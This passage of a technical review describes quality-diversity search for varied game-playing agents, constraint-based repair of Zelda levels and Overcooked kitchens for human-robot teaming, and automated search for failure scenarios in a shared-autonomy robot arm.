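They ran the search on one level in each of three simple games, using different pairs of measures, and obtained 33 archives of 4 to 49 agents each. The table shows four agents from an archive for a game modelled on *Zelda*, in which the player must take a key to a door while six monsters roam the dungeon. The figures are averages over 100 games.

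| What the agent values most | Games won | Monsters killed | Map explored | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 92% | 1.95 | 70% | 38 |
| Killing | 6% | 5.53 | 96% | 150 |
| Winning, new interactions and killing | 70% | 3.62 | 78% | 315 |
| New interactions and collecting | 0% | 3.32 | 35% | 1,411 |

The killer visits nearly the whole dungeon but rarely wins, presumably because it runs out of time. A developer who tested only with the winning agent would learn little about what happens in the last third of the map.

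The variety depended on the goals that the programmers supplied. In a simpler game about catching butterflies, one archive grew from 10 agents to 49 when they added an interest in new interactions. Playing 100 games per candidate was slow, and they had to stop the searches on the two more complex games early. Using the agents to find bugs had only been proposed. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021) applied MAP-Elites to a strategy game and also aimed for agents that played well. A later paper on playtesting teams, *Beyond Playing to Win* (2023), tested whether agents carry over to other levels and made a first attempt to detect design flaws with them.

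A test on a commercial game gives direct evidence that varied players find faults, though it used a related method without an archive. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the game company Electronic Arts trained attackers, through trial and error with rewards, to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of *NHL 26*. Twenty independent training runs found only two ways of scoring. Fuchs and colleagues then trained attackers one after another, and withheld the reward for any goal that matched an earlier attacker's type of shot and was taken from within two metres of the same spot. One set of ten runs found the original two ways of scoring and eight more.

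When the development team first saw the results, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The attackers used the same controls as a human player and could act only once every five frames, which made it more likely that people could copy them. Players are supposed to be able to score, so a goal alone doesn't prove a fault in the goalie, and the developers had to decide which strategies were exploits.

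### What the varied players test

The *Hearthstone* study varied the decks to test the cards. The playtesting teams were meant to expose faults in a level, and the hockey attackers exposed faults in a goalie. The pool of *Hanabi* partners was for testing how well a newcomer cooperates. Robotics researchers later varied the simulated human input to a robot to expose the robot's faults.

How realistic the players must be depends on what is being tested. If an artificial player walks through a wall, the game has a bug, even if no person would have tried this. A low score in *Hanabi* is harder to interpret, because the partner may have caused it. Even when Canaan and colleagues paired each agent with the best partner in its own archive, the average score was only about 13 out of 25. A new agent that scores 12 with such a pool may be doing nearly as well as any agent could, and its failures with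 the worst partners would matter only if real people played like them.

### Do the measures describe real players?

All these archives rest on the assumption that a few measures capture how real players differ. The papers give reasons for their choice of measures but little evidence from people. *Hearthstone* players consider the spread of mana costs when they build decks, but Fontaine and colleagues left comparing their program's habits with human styles to future work. Canaan and colleagues chose information per play partly because beginners at *Hanabi* usually play only cards they know everything about, while experienced players take more chances. They list as open questions which cells people would occupy and whether the measures capture human variation at all. *Beyond Playing to Win* states that its agents "do not necessarily simulate human behaviour".

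Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) have since applied the two *Hanabi* measures, communicativeness and information per play, to human games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, they trained artificial partners to imitate people, using more than 147,000 games from an online *Hanabi* site. They calculated both measures for the human games and the partners' games, and report that the two sets of results were consistent. This supports using the measures to check whether an imitation is roughly right. The comparison is less informative about how people differ from one another, especially since all the games followed one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested how well their partners predicted human moves.

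Another approach starts from types of player. Green, Charity and colleagues (2022), in *Persona-driven Dominant/Submissive Map (PDSM) Generation for Tutorials*, used three agents, a runner, a monster killer and a treasure collector, and sorted dungeon levels by how much health each had left at the end. They cite earlier studies in which such agents emulated players accurately, but three types could still leave out most of the people who play a game. Ingram, Van Alten and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*, instead used an unsupervised algorithm to identify play styles in recorded games, then trained agents to reproduce them at different levels of skill. This avoids guessing the important differences in advance, though a style missing from the recorded games will also be missing from the agents.

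## From Zelda repair to Overcooked kitchens

Constrained MAP-Elites keeps broken levels because random changes may eventually repair them. In 2020, several of the same researchers began repairing broken levels directly, using a program that finds the smallest set of changes needed for a level to meet its requirements. A year later, some of them used this method to generate kitchens in which a robot and a human cook together. This let them search for kitchens where the team did badly while excluding those where cooking was impossible.

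### Broken Zelda levels

In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2020), Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues used a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player again has to take a key to a door. They trained a GAN, the type of network that had produced the Mario scenes, on 50 human-made levels and generated 1,000 new ones. Only 24.3% were playable, and most of the rest had the wrong number of players, doors or keys. A GAN learns which tiles tend to appear near one another, but its training doesn't enforce rules such as "exactly one key".

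Repairing the broken levels worked much better than throwing them away and generating more. Without repair, nearly half of the playable levels repeated another one, so only 12.9% of the output was both playable and unique.

| Method | Playable | Playable and unique |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 24.3% | 12.9% |
| Network, then repair | 100% | 85.1% |
| Random tiles, then repair | 100% | 100% |

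For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite a playability rate of 58% for an earlier network whose designers added the playable levels it generated to its training data.

### How the repair works

The repair is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the requirements and the cost are expressed as weighted sums of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Solvers can handle millions of variables. A solver that runs to the end either returns a solution with the lowest possible cost or proves that no solution exists.

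The Zelda program has eight kinds of object: wall (w), floor (m), key (k), door (d), player (p) and three types of enemy (e₁, e₂, e₃). For every tile and every kind of object, a variable is 1 if the object is on that tile and 0 if it isn't. The first constraint puts exactly one object on each tile:

w + m + k + d + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + p = 1

Other constraints require one player, one key and one door in the whole level, and walls around the edge.

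The player must also be able to reach the key and the door. Zhang and colleagues express this as a flow, which one can picture as water spreading from the player's tile. The key and the door each absorb one unit of water, and water moves only between neighbouring tiles. At every tile, whatever comes in must go out again or be absorbed:

supply + inflow = demand + outflow

Water can enter a wall or a door but can't leave it. It must be able to enter obstacles because the door, which it has to reach, is one. If some flow satisfies all these equations, there is an open path from the player to the key and another from the player to the door.

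In the small level below, W is a wall, P the player, K the key, D the door and a dot is floor.

```
   Before              After

W W W W W W         W W W W W W
W P . W K W         W P . K W W
W D . W . W         W D . W . W
W W W W W W         W W W W W W
```

On the left, the door gets its unit of water directly from the player, but the inner wall blocks the key's unit. The solver therefore has to change the level, and it looks for the change with the lowest total penalty. Moving an object by one tile has a penalty of 1, and deleting an object has a penalty of 10. Adding an object has no separate penalty, because every tile already holds an object (floor counts as one) that must be removed first.

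Making a hole in the inner wall deletes a piece of wall, which carries a penalty of 10. Swapping the key with the wall to its left moves two objects by one tile each, for a penalty of 2. Every other repair has a higher penalty, so the solver returns the level on the right. The floor tile in the bottom right corner is now sealed off, but the rules allow this because only the key and the door have to be reachable.

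A simpler measure would count the tiles that differ between the two levels. It would favour the hole in the wall, which changes one tile instead of two. Zhang and colleagues preferred their own measure because it tends to keep a level's objects. In their example, counting changed tiles led the solver to replace an enemy with a wall, whereas the movement-based measure led it to keep the enemy by swapping it with a neighbouring wall. The weights of 1 and 10 are a design choice, and some designers might prefer the hole in the small level above.

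The real Zelda levels needed 6,858 variables and 2,777 constraints each, and the solver took 0.13 seconds on average.

### Difficulty as a constraint

Another rule limits enemies to less than 60% of the available space so that the level is not too difficult. A solver can handle this rule because it only requires arithmetic, but it is a crude measure of difficulty because it ignores where the enemies stand. A room with enemies on half of its free tiles passes, and so does a level whose only enemy stands in a narrow passage that the player has to use.

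The 100% figure follows from the method, since the solver returns only levels that meet the constraints, and the playability test checked for properties that those constraints enforce. No person or program played the repaired levels as part of the test. The Zelda check can approve levels that nobody could survive, which is the opposite of the Mario check's possible error of rejecting scenes that people could finish. Zhang and colleagues concede that a level may meet every constraint and still be too hard in practice.

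A repaired level can be playable without resembling a human design. Repairing random tiles, for example, produced levels that were all playable and all different, but they looked like clutter. Human designers also tend to put the key far from the door so that the player has to explore. The shortest path between the two averaged 12.5 tiles in human-made levels, 8.6 in repaired network levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones, so the network had learned only a little of this pattern.

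The network did better on local tile patterns. Zhang and colleagues compared these patterns with those of the human-made levels, using the same kind of statistical distance as in the Mario study. The repaired levels scored 0.108 and the network's own playable levels scored 0.272, where lower means more similar. This is probably because the levels that are playable without repair are a small and unrepresentative part of what the network learned, while repair makes the rest playable.

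Zhang and colleagues also tried building part of the solver into the network's training. To save time, they included only the rules about the number of objects. After 55 hours of training, 747 of 1,000 generated levels were playable and unique, and the path from key to door had grown to 10.1 tiles. They describe these results as preliminary.

The method works on any game whose map can be represented as a finite set of places with connections between them. It needed only small changes for *Pac-Man*, including a rule against dead ends, and repairs took 3.22 seconds on average. Platform games such as *Mario* are harder because whether a player can cross a gap depends on the physics of the jump. A designer would have to approximate those physics with a rule such as a maximum distance between platforms.

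### Kitchens where a team can always cook

*Overcooked* is a video game in which players prepare meals together in awkwardly arranged kitchens. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified research version with two agents, one representing a human and the other a robot. The agents must deliver two soups within 100 time steps. For each soup, they carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait ten steps, put the soup on a dish and take it to the serving counter.

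Robotics researchers usually study how the robot's program affects such teamwork. Fontaine and colleagues wanted to show that the room also affects it, even when the program stays the same. They trained a GAN on kitchens based on 77 levels from the commercial games, and the GAN then turned lists of 32 numbers into new kitchens. CMA-ME, the algorithm that had filled the most cells in the Mario study, chose the numbers. The solver repaired each kitchen, the two agents cooked in it, and the result went into an archive.

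The repair follows the Zelda program, with different rules. Each kitchen has one human, one robot, and one or two of each kind of station (onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots and serving counters), with at most six stations. The human must be able to reach every station, every floor tile and the robot, so a sealed-off floor tile like the one in the small Zelda level would be illegal. The penalty for deleting an object is 20 instead of 10.

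Fontaine and colleagues say that repair guarantees a solvable kitchen, but they note an exception in their appendix. The constraints check only the human's paths, on the reasoning that if the human can reach the robot, the robot can reach everything else. This fails if the floor forms a single line, because two agents can't pass each other in a corridor one tile wide. They found the constraint sufficient in practice for large kitchens. The constraints also don't account for time, so a kitchen can meet all of them and still be too spread out for two soups in 100 steps.

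Even so, because repair made every kitchen usable before the agents entered it, the search could optimise for how well the team performed rather than for playability, which was the objective in the Mario work on GANs. Fontaine and colleagues scored each run first by the number of soups delivered and then by how early they were delivered, and they could maximise or minimise this score. Without repair, a search for low scores would have filled its archive with impossible kitchens, like the walled-off level in the earlier Mario example.

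In the first experiment, the two agents followed a joint plan worked out in advance, and the search maximised performance. The measures were the differences between the robot and the human in onions carried, dishes carried and soups delivered. The archive included kitchens where one agent did all the work, typically because the stations all lay along a narrow corridor and only the agent inside it could reach them quickly. In other kitchens, the stations stood close together in the open, and the agents shared the work evenly.

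Fontaine and colleagues also tested whether they needed the network and the search algorithm. When MAP-Elites worked directly on tiles, with the same repair, it produced kitchens with empty rooms and little of the partial symmetry that human designers favour. Feeding random numbers to the network worked fairly well. In one comparison, where the measures described how smoothly the agents worked together, random inputs filled 563 cells after 10,000 kitchens, compared with 624 for CMA-ME. The difference was mainly in unusual kitchens, such as those with narrow dead-end corridors.

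### The gap between knowing and guessing

A real robot working beside a person has no joint plan to follow, so in the later experiments the robot had to infer the human's current subtask, such as fetching an onion or a dish. It kept a probability for each possible subtask, raised the probability of those the human seemed to be moving towards, and chose its own next subtask to minimise the expected cost. This method, called QMDP planning, simplifies the calculation by assuming that all uncertainty about the human will disappear after the next step.

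The simulated human followed simple rules. It always chose the most urgent subtask without considering the robot. If the two agents blocked each other, both moved randomly until they were free.

Fontaine and colleagues now wanted to find kitchens where the robot's inference let the team down. Minimising the team's score would have turned up many kitchens that were merely inconvenient, with the onions a long way from the pot. They therefore simulated each kitchen with a second robot as well, which always knew the human's subtask, and maximised the difference:

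gap = score with the robot that knows − score with the robot that infers

Some invented scores show how this works.

| Kitchen | Robot knows | Robot infers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact and open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Onions far from the pot | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No pot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow corridor by the dishes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A search for the lowest score would choose the kitchen without a pot. The gap between the two robots' scores is zero there, because knowing the human's mind doesn't help when there is nothing to cook in. It doesn't help in the kitchen with the distant onions either. A search for the largest gap would choose the corridor, where the robot that knows the human's mind does well and the robot that has to guess does badly.

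The knowing robot is a reference solver, as defined earlier. The repair shows only that certain paths exist, whereas a large gap shows that a team managed to cook in the same kitchen with the same simulated human. This is better evidence that the kitchen did not cause the failure.

Fontaine and colleagues describe two failures from the resulting archive. In one kitchen, the simulated human picks up an onion just as the robot puts the third onion into the pot. The pot is now full and no other is free. The human's rules don't cover this situation, so it walks to the pot and waits there, in the robot's way.

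In the other kitchen, the two agents get stuck in a narrow corridor in front of an onion dispenser. The human wants to get past the robot to fetch a dish, but one of the random moves meant to free them takes the human a step back towards the dispenser. The robot infers the human's goal from changes in distance, so it wrongly concludes that the human wants an onion, and it stays where it is.

The second failure is the intended kind, a fault of inference in which the robot treats a random step as a sign of intent. The first is mostly a fault in the simulated human. The knowing robot presumably avoided the awkward coincidence by doing its jobs in a different order or at different times. So the gap can rule out bad kitchens, but it doesn't show which part of the simulation went wrong. Both findings were useful for debugging.

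Researchers who generate training environments for learning agents use a similar quantity called regret, the difference between the best possible performance on a level and the agent's own. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that searching for high regret does not favor unsolvable levels, because regret on them is at most zero.

Regret can stay high even when the agent has no way to improve, and this weakness applies to the kitchens as well. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. A policy given the goal's location would always score 1, but an agent without that information can only guess, so its regret stays high however well it has learned. A generator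 that seeks high regret will therefore keep producing T-mazes and neglect ordinary mazes where the agent could still improve.

Suppose the onions and the dishes in a kitchen are at the end of the same long corridor. The human's first steps would be the same for either one, so no robot could infer the subtask in time. A robot that already knew the subtask would still do better, so the gap would be large even if the other robot's inference were faultless. To tell such a case from a real mistake, someone has to watch what happened, as Fontaine and colleagues did for their two kitchens.

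### Noisy humans and real ones

Unlike people, the simulated human always follows its rules. Fontaine and colleagues first tested how much this mattered by making the simulated human act at random some of the time. They measured the kitchens again and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the kitchens stayed in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the old order couldn't be used to predict the new one.

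The table covers three of the measures. Concurrent motion is the share of the task during which both agents are active, and time stuck is the number of steps in which they block each other. The difference in soups delivered comes from the archive that maximised performance.

| Random human actions | Concurrent motion | Time stuck | Difference in soups delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
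| 5% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Even without added noise, the correlations are below 1 because stuck agents move randomly to get free, which makes every run slightly different. When half of the human's actions are random, the correlation for concurrent motion falls to 0.34, and a kitchen's original position in the archive is almost useless for predicting who will deliver the soups. The *Hanabi* agents had the same problem, since their position in the archive depended on the partner they were measured with.

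Random actions imitate a person poorly, so Fontaine and colleagues also ran a study with 27 people aged 20 to 30. Participants controlled the human cook with a keyboard and worked with the inferring robot in 12 kitchens, in random order. In simulation, three of the kitchens had produced an even workload, three an uneven workload, three high fluency (smooth teamwork) and three low fluency.

Most of the differences also appeared with real people. The work was split significantly less evenly in the "uneven" kitchens for onions and for soups delivered, but not for dishes. Concurrent motion was significantly higher in the "high fluency" kitchens. The search had found kitchens that changed how people and a robot worked together, although it had never involved a real person.

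The time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. The simulated human never gives way on purpose, so a jam could last much longer in simulation than it would with a person. Some of the failures in the archive, such as the simulated human standing in front of a full pot, are therefore likely to be milder in reality.

The study measured workload and fluency, not the gap between the two robots, so we can't tell from it how often the failures of inference would occur with people. Participants' comments suggest that the robot's behaviour varied. One praised it for standing aside in a narrow passage, while others complained that it blocked their way or started on the same job as they did. Most said that long, narrow paths made a kitchen harder, especially where there was no way round.

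### Faster repair, and repair without guarantees

Later work on games has dealt with two weaknesses of the solver, which can be slow and needs rules that can be written as equations. To speed up the solver, Bazzaz and Cooper (2024), in *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to tell solvable levels from unsolvable ones and used standard explanation methods to find the tiles that most influenced its classification. The solver's penalty was then 1 for changing a tile in the largest region flagged this way and 10 for changing any other tile.

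For Mario levels of 14 by 18 tiles, this reduced the median repair time from about 1,160 seconds to about 720. It made little difference in a simple cave game, where most repairs took only a few seconds. The times leave out levels that the solver had not repaired after 4,000 seconds, so the methods' averages cover somewhat different sets of levels. Guidance also raised the mean number of tiles changed in a Mario repair from 1.1 to 3.6 or 5.1, depending on the explanation method, though the median stayed at one. This increase is expected, because several changes in the low-penalty region can carry a smaller total penalty than one change elsewhere.

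Writing down the rules is hardest in games with realistic physics. In *Angry Birds*, players knock down towers of blocks, and a generated tower may collapse before anyone touches it. In *From Unstable to Playable*, Farrokhimaleki, Rahmati and Zhao (2025) removed one to four blocks from stable towers and trained a network to find the gaps. They then used it to fill gaps with wooden blocks in 8,000 levels generated by a GAN. The repair fixed 17.8% of the unstable levels if "stable" means that no block moves when the level loads, and 45.3% if it means only that no block is destroyed.

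Even the lower rate more than doubled the number of stable levels, from 945 to 2,199. But the grid solver either finds a repair or proves that none exists, and this method guarantees neither. In about 24% of the failed repairs, the network found no gap to fill, and in the rest, filling gaps was not enough. "Playable" also means only that the tower stays up here, and it may still be impossible to knock down with the birds provided.

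*Evolutionary Level Repair* (Bhaumik, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the solver with evolutionary search, including quality-diversity algorithms. It applied the search to levels from a learned generator, which had the right style but were often broken. A solver returns the smallest repair, while a quality-diversity search can offer a designer several different ones. However, the search can't prove that a repair is the smallest possible or that no repair exists.

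Better generators may also need less repair. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) trained a network to fill in hidden tiles in *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no information about solvability, yet 77.4% of its puzzles were solvable, and removing a single wall fixed 94.5% of the rest. The solvable share was far higher than the 24.3% for Zelda, even though *Sokoban* is a harder case because a player may be able to reach every box and still have no way to solve the puzzle. Training data may explain much of the difference, since Baghal had 450,000 puzzles and Zhang and colleagues had 50 levels. The 22.6% that were unsolvable would still be a serious problem for a failure search.

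Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, generated *Overcooked* kitchens that needed no repair. Their generator takes the walls of five well-known kitchens and puts the essential stations only where the agents can reach them. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and is fast enough for training at ten million steps a minute. They used the kitchens to train agents, not to find faults. In a study with people, agents trained on many kitchens with a single partner scored higher than agents trained with many partners on one kitchen. Jha and colleagues point out that an earlier attempt to generate training kitchens for *Overcooked* had not excluded impossible ones. Their own method excludes them but restricts the layouts, since every kitchen takes its walls from the five originals.

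### Repair moves to robots

Robotics researchers have since used the solver to repair warehouse layouts and arrangements of objects. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) uses MAP-Elites to search for warehouse layouts that let robots move goods quickly, and repairs each layout with the method from the Zelda and *Overcooked* studies. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) extends the repair from grids to objects that can lie anywhere on a work surface. The solver keeps the objects inside the workspace and prevents them from overlapping, while minimising the sum of the squared distances it moves them.

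Repair can also hide a poor search. If the solver rewrites most of a layout, the score reflects the solver's design more than the one the search proposed. This problem became pressing with warehouses, because both the solver and the simulation slow down as layouts grow. Optimising a warehouse of only 36 by 33 tiles had taken up to 24 hours on a 64-core machine. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) therefore evolved small neural networks that generate layouts of any size from local rules. They added a bonus to the objective for layouts that the solver left mostly unchanged. The networks learned to produce nearly valid layouts themselves, and their designs worked better when enlarged. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026)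 search for failures in robot models and similarly subtract the size of each repair from the feedback that guides the search.

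## A shared-control robot arm

In December 2020, before the kitchen tests, Fontaine and Nikolaidis posted *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They used MAP-Elites to search for situations where a robot arm fails the person steering it. Both had worked on the Mario scenes, and they describe generating such scenarios as closely related to generating video game levels. They also point to the quality-diversity work that Gravina and colleagues had surveyed.

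Fontaine and Nikolaidis were dissatisfied with the usual way of testing. The people who design a robot's program tend to write the few test situations too, and they may unconsciously place the objects far apart or instruct participants in a way that suits the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how erratic a user can be before the system fails, and how far apart two objects must be for the robot to tell which one the user wants.

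### How the arm shares control

Steering a robot arm by joystick is tedious, partly because a joystick has fewer directions of movement than the arm. Under "shared autonomy", the person steers and the robot helps. Helping is difficult because the robot isn't told which object the person wants to grasp.

The program under test came from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015). Like the *Overcooked* robot, it keeps a probability for each object the user might want and plans with the QMDP shortcut. It updates the probabilities according to how sensible the user's latest command would be for each object. Since it plans for all the objects at once, it can help before it is sure which one the user wants. For example, if every object lies ahead, it moves forward.

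Javdani and colleagues tested the program with ten people and three objects placed side by side on a table. Participants grasped the objects faster and with less joystick input than when they used an older method, which helps only once it can predict the target with high confidence. They still tended to prefer the older method, though the difference was not statistically significant. One complained that the new program seemed to have a mind of its own, and people who preferred the older method often opposed the robot's movements.

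### Nine numbers for a scenario

Nine numbers describe a scenario with two bottles on the table. Four give the bottles' positions, and the other five describe how the simulated user steers towards one of them. The user steers through five points evenly spaced on a straight line, and each of these five numbers shifts one point sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The user's command is strong when the next point is far away and weak when it is close. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this rule because people in their pilot studies pushed hard to correct the robot's path and then eased off.

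The objective is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle. A run ends after 10 seconds, so every failure scores 10.

They used three measures, two at a time:

- The distance between the bottles runs from 0 to 32 centimetres. With three bottles, it is the distance from the wanted bottle to its nearest neighbour.
- Variation describes how far the user strays from the straight line. It is the square root of d₁² + … + d₅², where the d's are the five sideways shifts, and it runs from 0 to about 11 centimetres.
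- Rationality is a statistical estimate of how consistently the user's commands point at the wanted bottle.

The search could place bottles only within a 25 by 20 centimetre rectangle, entirely within the arm's reach. This limit serves as a playability rule, excluding scenarios like the walled-off Mario level without repair or a checking program. The search can still produce impossible scenarios in which two bottles overlap, but Fontaine and Nikolaidis say these can be ignored.

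### MAP-Elites against random sampling

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, the single-objective optimiser from the Mario study. Each algorithm ran five times on each of three grids, making 45 trials of 10,000 scenarios. A trial took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. The table gives the average coverage and, in brackets, the QD-score.

| Algorithm | Distance and rationality, two bottles | Distance and variation, two bottles | Distance and variation, three bottles |
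|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3% (3,464) | 48.4% (7,782) | 41.9% (7,586) |
| CMA-ES | 24.8% (4,540) | 38.9% (7,422) | 34.5% (7,265) |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8% (10,128) | 63.0% (11,216) | 57.4% (11,204) |

MAP-Elites was ahead on every grid. On the middle grid, with 2,500 cells, the average completion time of the elites (the score divided by the number of filled cells) was 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites, 6.4 for random sampling and 7.6 for CMA-ES. So CMA-ES found somewhat harder scenarios on average, but it filled far fewer cells.

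Random sampling does badly because its scenarios bunch together on the measures. Variation is near zero only when all five shifts are near zero, and near the maximum only when all five are near their limits. Usually some are large and some small, so about three-quarters of random scenarios have a variation between 5 and 8 centimetres, and fewer than one in 10,000 falls below 1 centimetre. Distances bunch too, because two bottles are 32 centimetres apart only if they stand in opposite corners. Random users bunch at the low end of the rationality scale, since one point well off the line is often enough to make a user look irrational.

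A random test of 10,000 scenarios would therefore include almost no users who steer nearly perfectly. MAP-Elites reaches them in small steps, starting from users who are fairly steady.

### Two bottles in a line

Most of the archive was as expected. The arm reached the right bottle quickly when users were steady and the bottles were far apart. With erratic users it often went to the wrong bottle, because the program treats movement toward a bottle, even stray movement, as a sign that the user wants that bottle.

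But the archive also held failures with nearly perfect users. In one, one bottle stands close behind the other from the robot's position, and the user wants the far one. The arm stops at the near bottle on the way and stays there until time runs out, although the user keeps steering towards the far one.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis read the program's published code and traced the failure to a combination of two things. The first is the cost that the program assigns to each step. For a bottle at distance d from the robot's hand,

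cost = α if d is greater than δ

cost = α × d/δ if d is at most δ

where α is a constant and δ is a fixed threshold. Far from a bottle every step costs the same, and close to it the cost falls in proportion to the distance. The reason for this shape appears in a longer account of the program, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017): people move quickly while they are far from an object and slow down near it to line up the hand. Lingering near an object therefore counts as evidence of wanting it, and the program shifts probability to that object by design.

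An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Let α be 1 and δ be 10 centimetres, and suppose the hand is 2 centimetres from the near bottle and 12 from the far one. The cost of a step is 0.2 if the user wants the near bottle and 1 if the user wants the far one. In the program's model of the user, a step with almost no input has a probability of roughly e^(−cost). Each such step therefore multiplies the odds of the near bottle over the far one by e^0.8, or about 2.2. After ten steps, the odds have grown by a factor of about 3,000. At the program's 50 steps a second, this takes a fifth of a second.

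The second cause is the simulated user's weak input. The arm's motion is the sum of the user's command and the robot's own. The user's command is small close to one of the five points. By then the robot assigns a high probability to the near bottle being the goal, and its opposing command is strong enough to cancel the user's.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis checked this explanation. When they removed the sloping part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle, both here and in a failure with an erratic user. When they made the simulated user push as hard as possible, the arm came free. They conclude that a real person could always reach the right bottle eventually, but would have to work against the robot. They also reproduced the failures on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures were not just artifacts of the simulator.

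The finding about pushing hard makes the failure less serious than a score of 10 suggests, because people in the 2015 study did push against the robot when it went somewhere they didn't want. The failure would probably cause a real user extra effort and annoyance, and it is still worth fixing. The reproduction doesn't show how often people would run into it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a study in which the objects are in the same places and participants steer as they like.

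They suggest making δ depend on how far apart the objects are, so that the slopes around two close bottles don't overlap. The program could also limit its confidence in any one target, or allow for the user changing their mind. Nikolaidis later wrote that they had used the failures to refine the cost function and stop the arm from failing this way.

The original user study was unlikely to expose the problem because its three objects stood side by side. Random simulation was also unlikely to find it, since it produces few steady users.

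### Comparing two ways of helping

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the same search to compare the 2015 program with linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's. They gave the robot's command a weight of 0.6. They used only one bottle, so that the robot couldn't mistake the target, and put an obstacle between the bottle and the arm.

A crash ends the run, so a quick crash would score low on completion time even though it is worse than a delay. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore made collision a separate measure, so half of the archive is reserved for crashes. The other two measures were the user's variation and the sideways distance between the bottle and the obstacle.

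With linear blending, that half filled up, and it included crashes even when the user was nearly perfect. Averaging the user's and the robot's plans causes this. If the user steers 10 centimetres to the right of the obstacle and the robot 10 centimetres to the left, the blended path can pass 2 centimetres to the left of the obstacle's centre, so the arm hits it even though both plans are safe. An earlier theoretical analysis had predicted this.

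The 2015 program avoids the problem because it treats the user's commands as evidence about the target and plans a single path. Its collision half stayed nearly empty, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few crashes there to delays in the simulator. Coverage was 69% for blending and 47% for the 2015 program. Many of the extra cells for blending held crashes, so higher coverage is not the advantage here that it would be in designing game levels. The comparison rests on one run of the search, so the exact percentages may not mean much.

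The 2015 program also had a weakness. When the bottle stood exactly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes alternated between reaching for the bottle and backing away until the 15-second time limit ran out.

### Why equal scores stall a search

Every run in which the arm runs out of time scores 10, whether it came close to succeeding or had no chance, so the objective is flat across these failures. Nikolaidis points out that a search has to get out of such flat regions to find different kinds of failure.

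This affects some algorithms more than others. CMA-ES ranks each batch of candidates by score and moves towards the best ones, so it has no direction to follow if the whole batch scores 10. CMA-ME, which did best on Mario and was used to choose the kitchens, ranks candidates by how much they improve the archive. This works while there are empty cells nearby. Once timeouts fill those cells, no new candidate can beat a 10, so none counts as an improvement and the algorithm keeps restarting. MAP-Elites doesn't stall in the same way because it never uses scores to choose a direction, but it keeps making undirected changes.

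Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, dealt with this by changing what a newcomer has to beat. In their algorithm, CMA-MAE, each cell has a bar that starts low and rises gradually. Whenever a solution clears the bar, the bar moves part of the way towards that solution's score:

new bar = (1 − a) × old bar + a × score

Suppose a is 0.1, the bar starts at 0 and every scenario scores 10.

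| Earlier visits to the cell | Bar | Gain from another timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

All the timeouts are equally bad for the robot, but one in a rarely visited cell now counts for more, so the search moves towards less-explored parts of the grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that on a completely flat objective, this is equivalent to moving towards the least-visited cells. A cell's acceptance threshold can be lower than its best score so far, so a worse solution may replace a better one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore keep a separate copy of the best solution in each cell.

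Setting a to 0 turns the algorithm into CMA-ES, and setting it to 1 makes it essentially CMA-ME. On an artificial problem with a large flat region, CMA-ME covered 34.5% of the grid, MAP-Elites 47.1%, and CMA-MAE, with a at 0.01, 79.3%. Values of a from 0.001 to 0.1 all gave similar coverage, between 77% and 84%.

The slowly rising bar also helps where scores differ. CMA-ME leaves a good region as soon as it has filled the cells there, while CMA-MAE has more time to find rare, high-scoring solutions because it searches the region for longer.

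### A robot that learns what to test

Simulating the joystick task takes a few seconds, but many tasks people share with robots last minutes, and simulating 10,000 of them takes a lot of computation. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to predict how a scenario would turn out.

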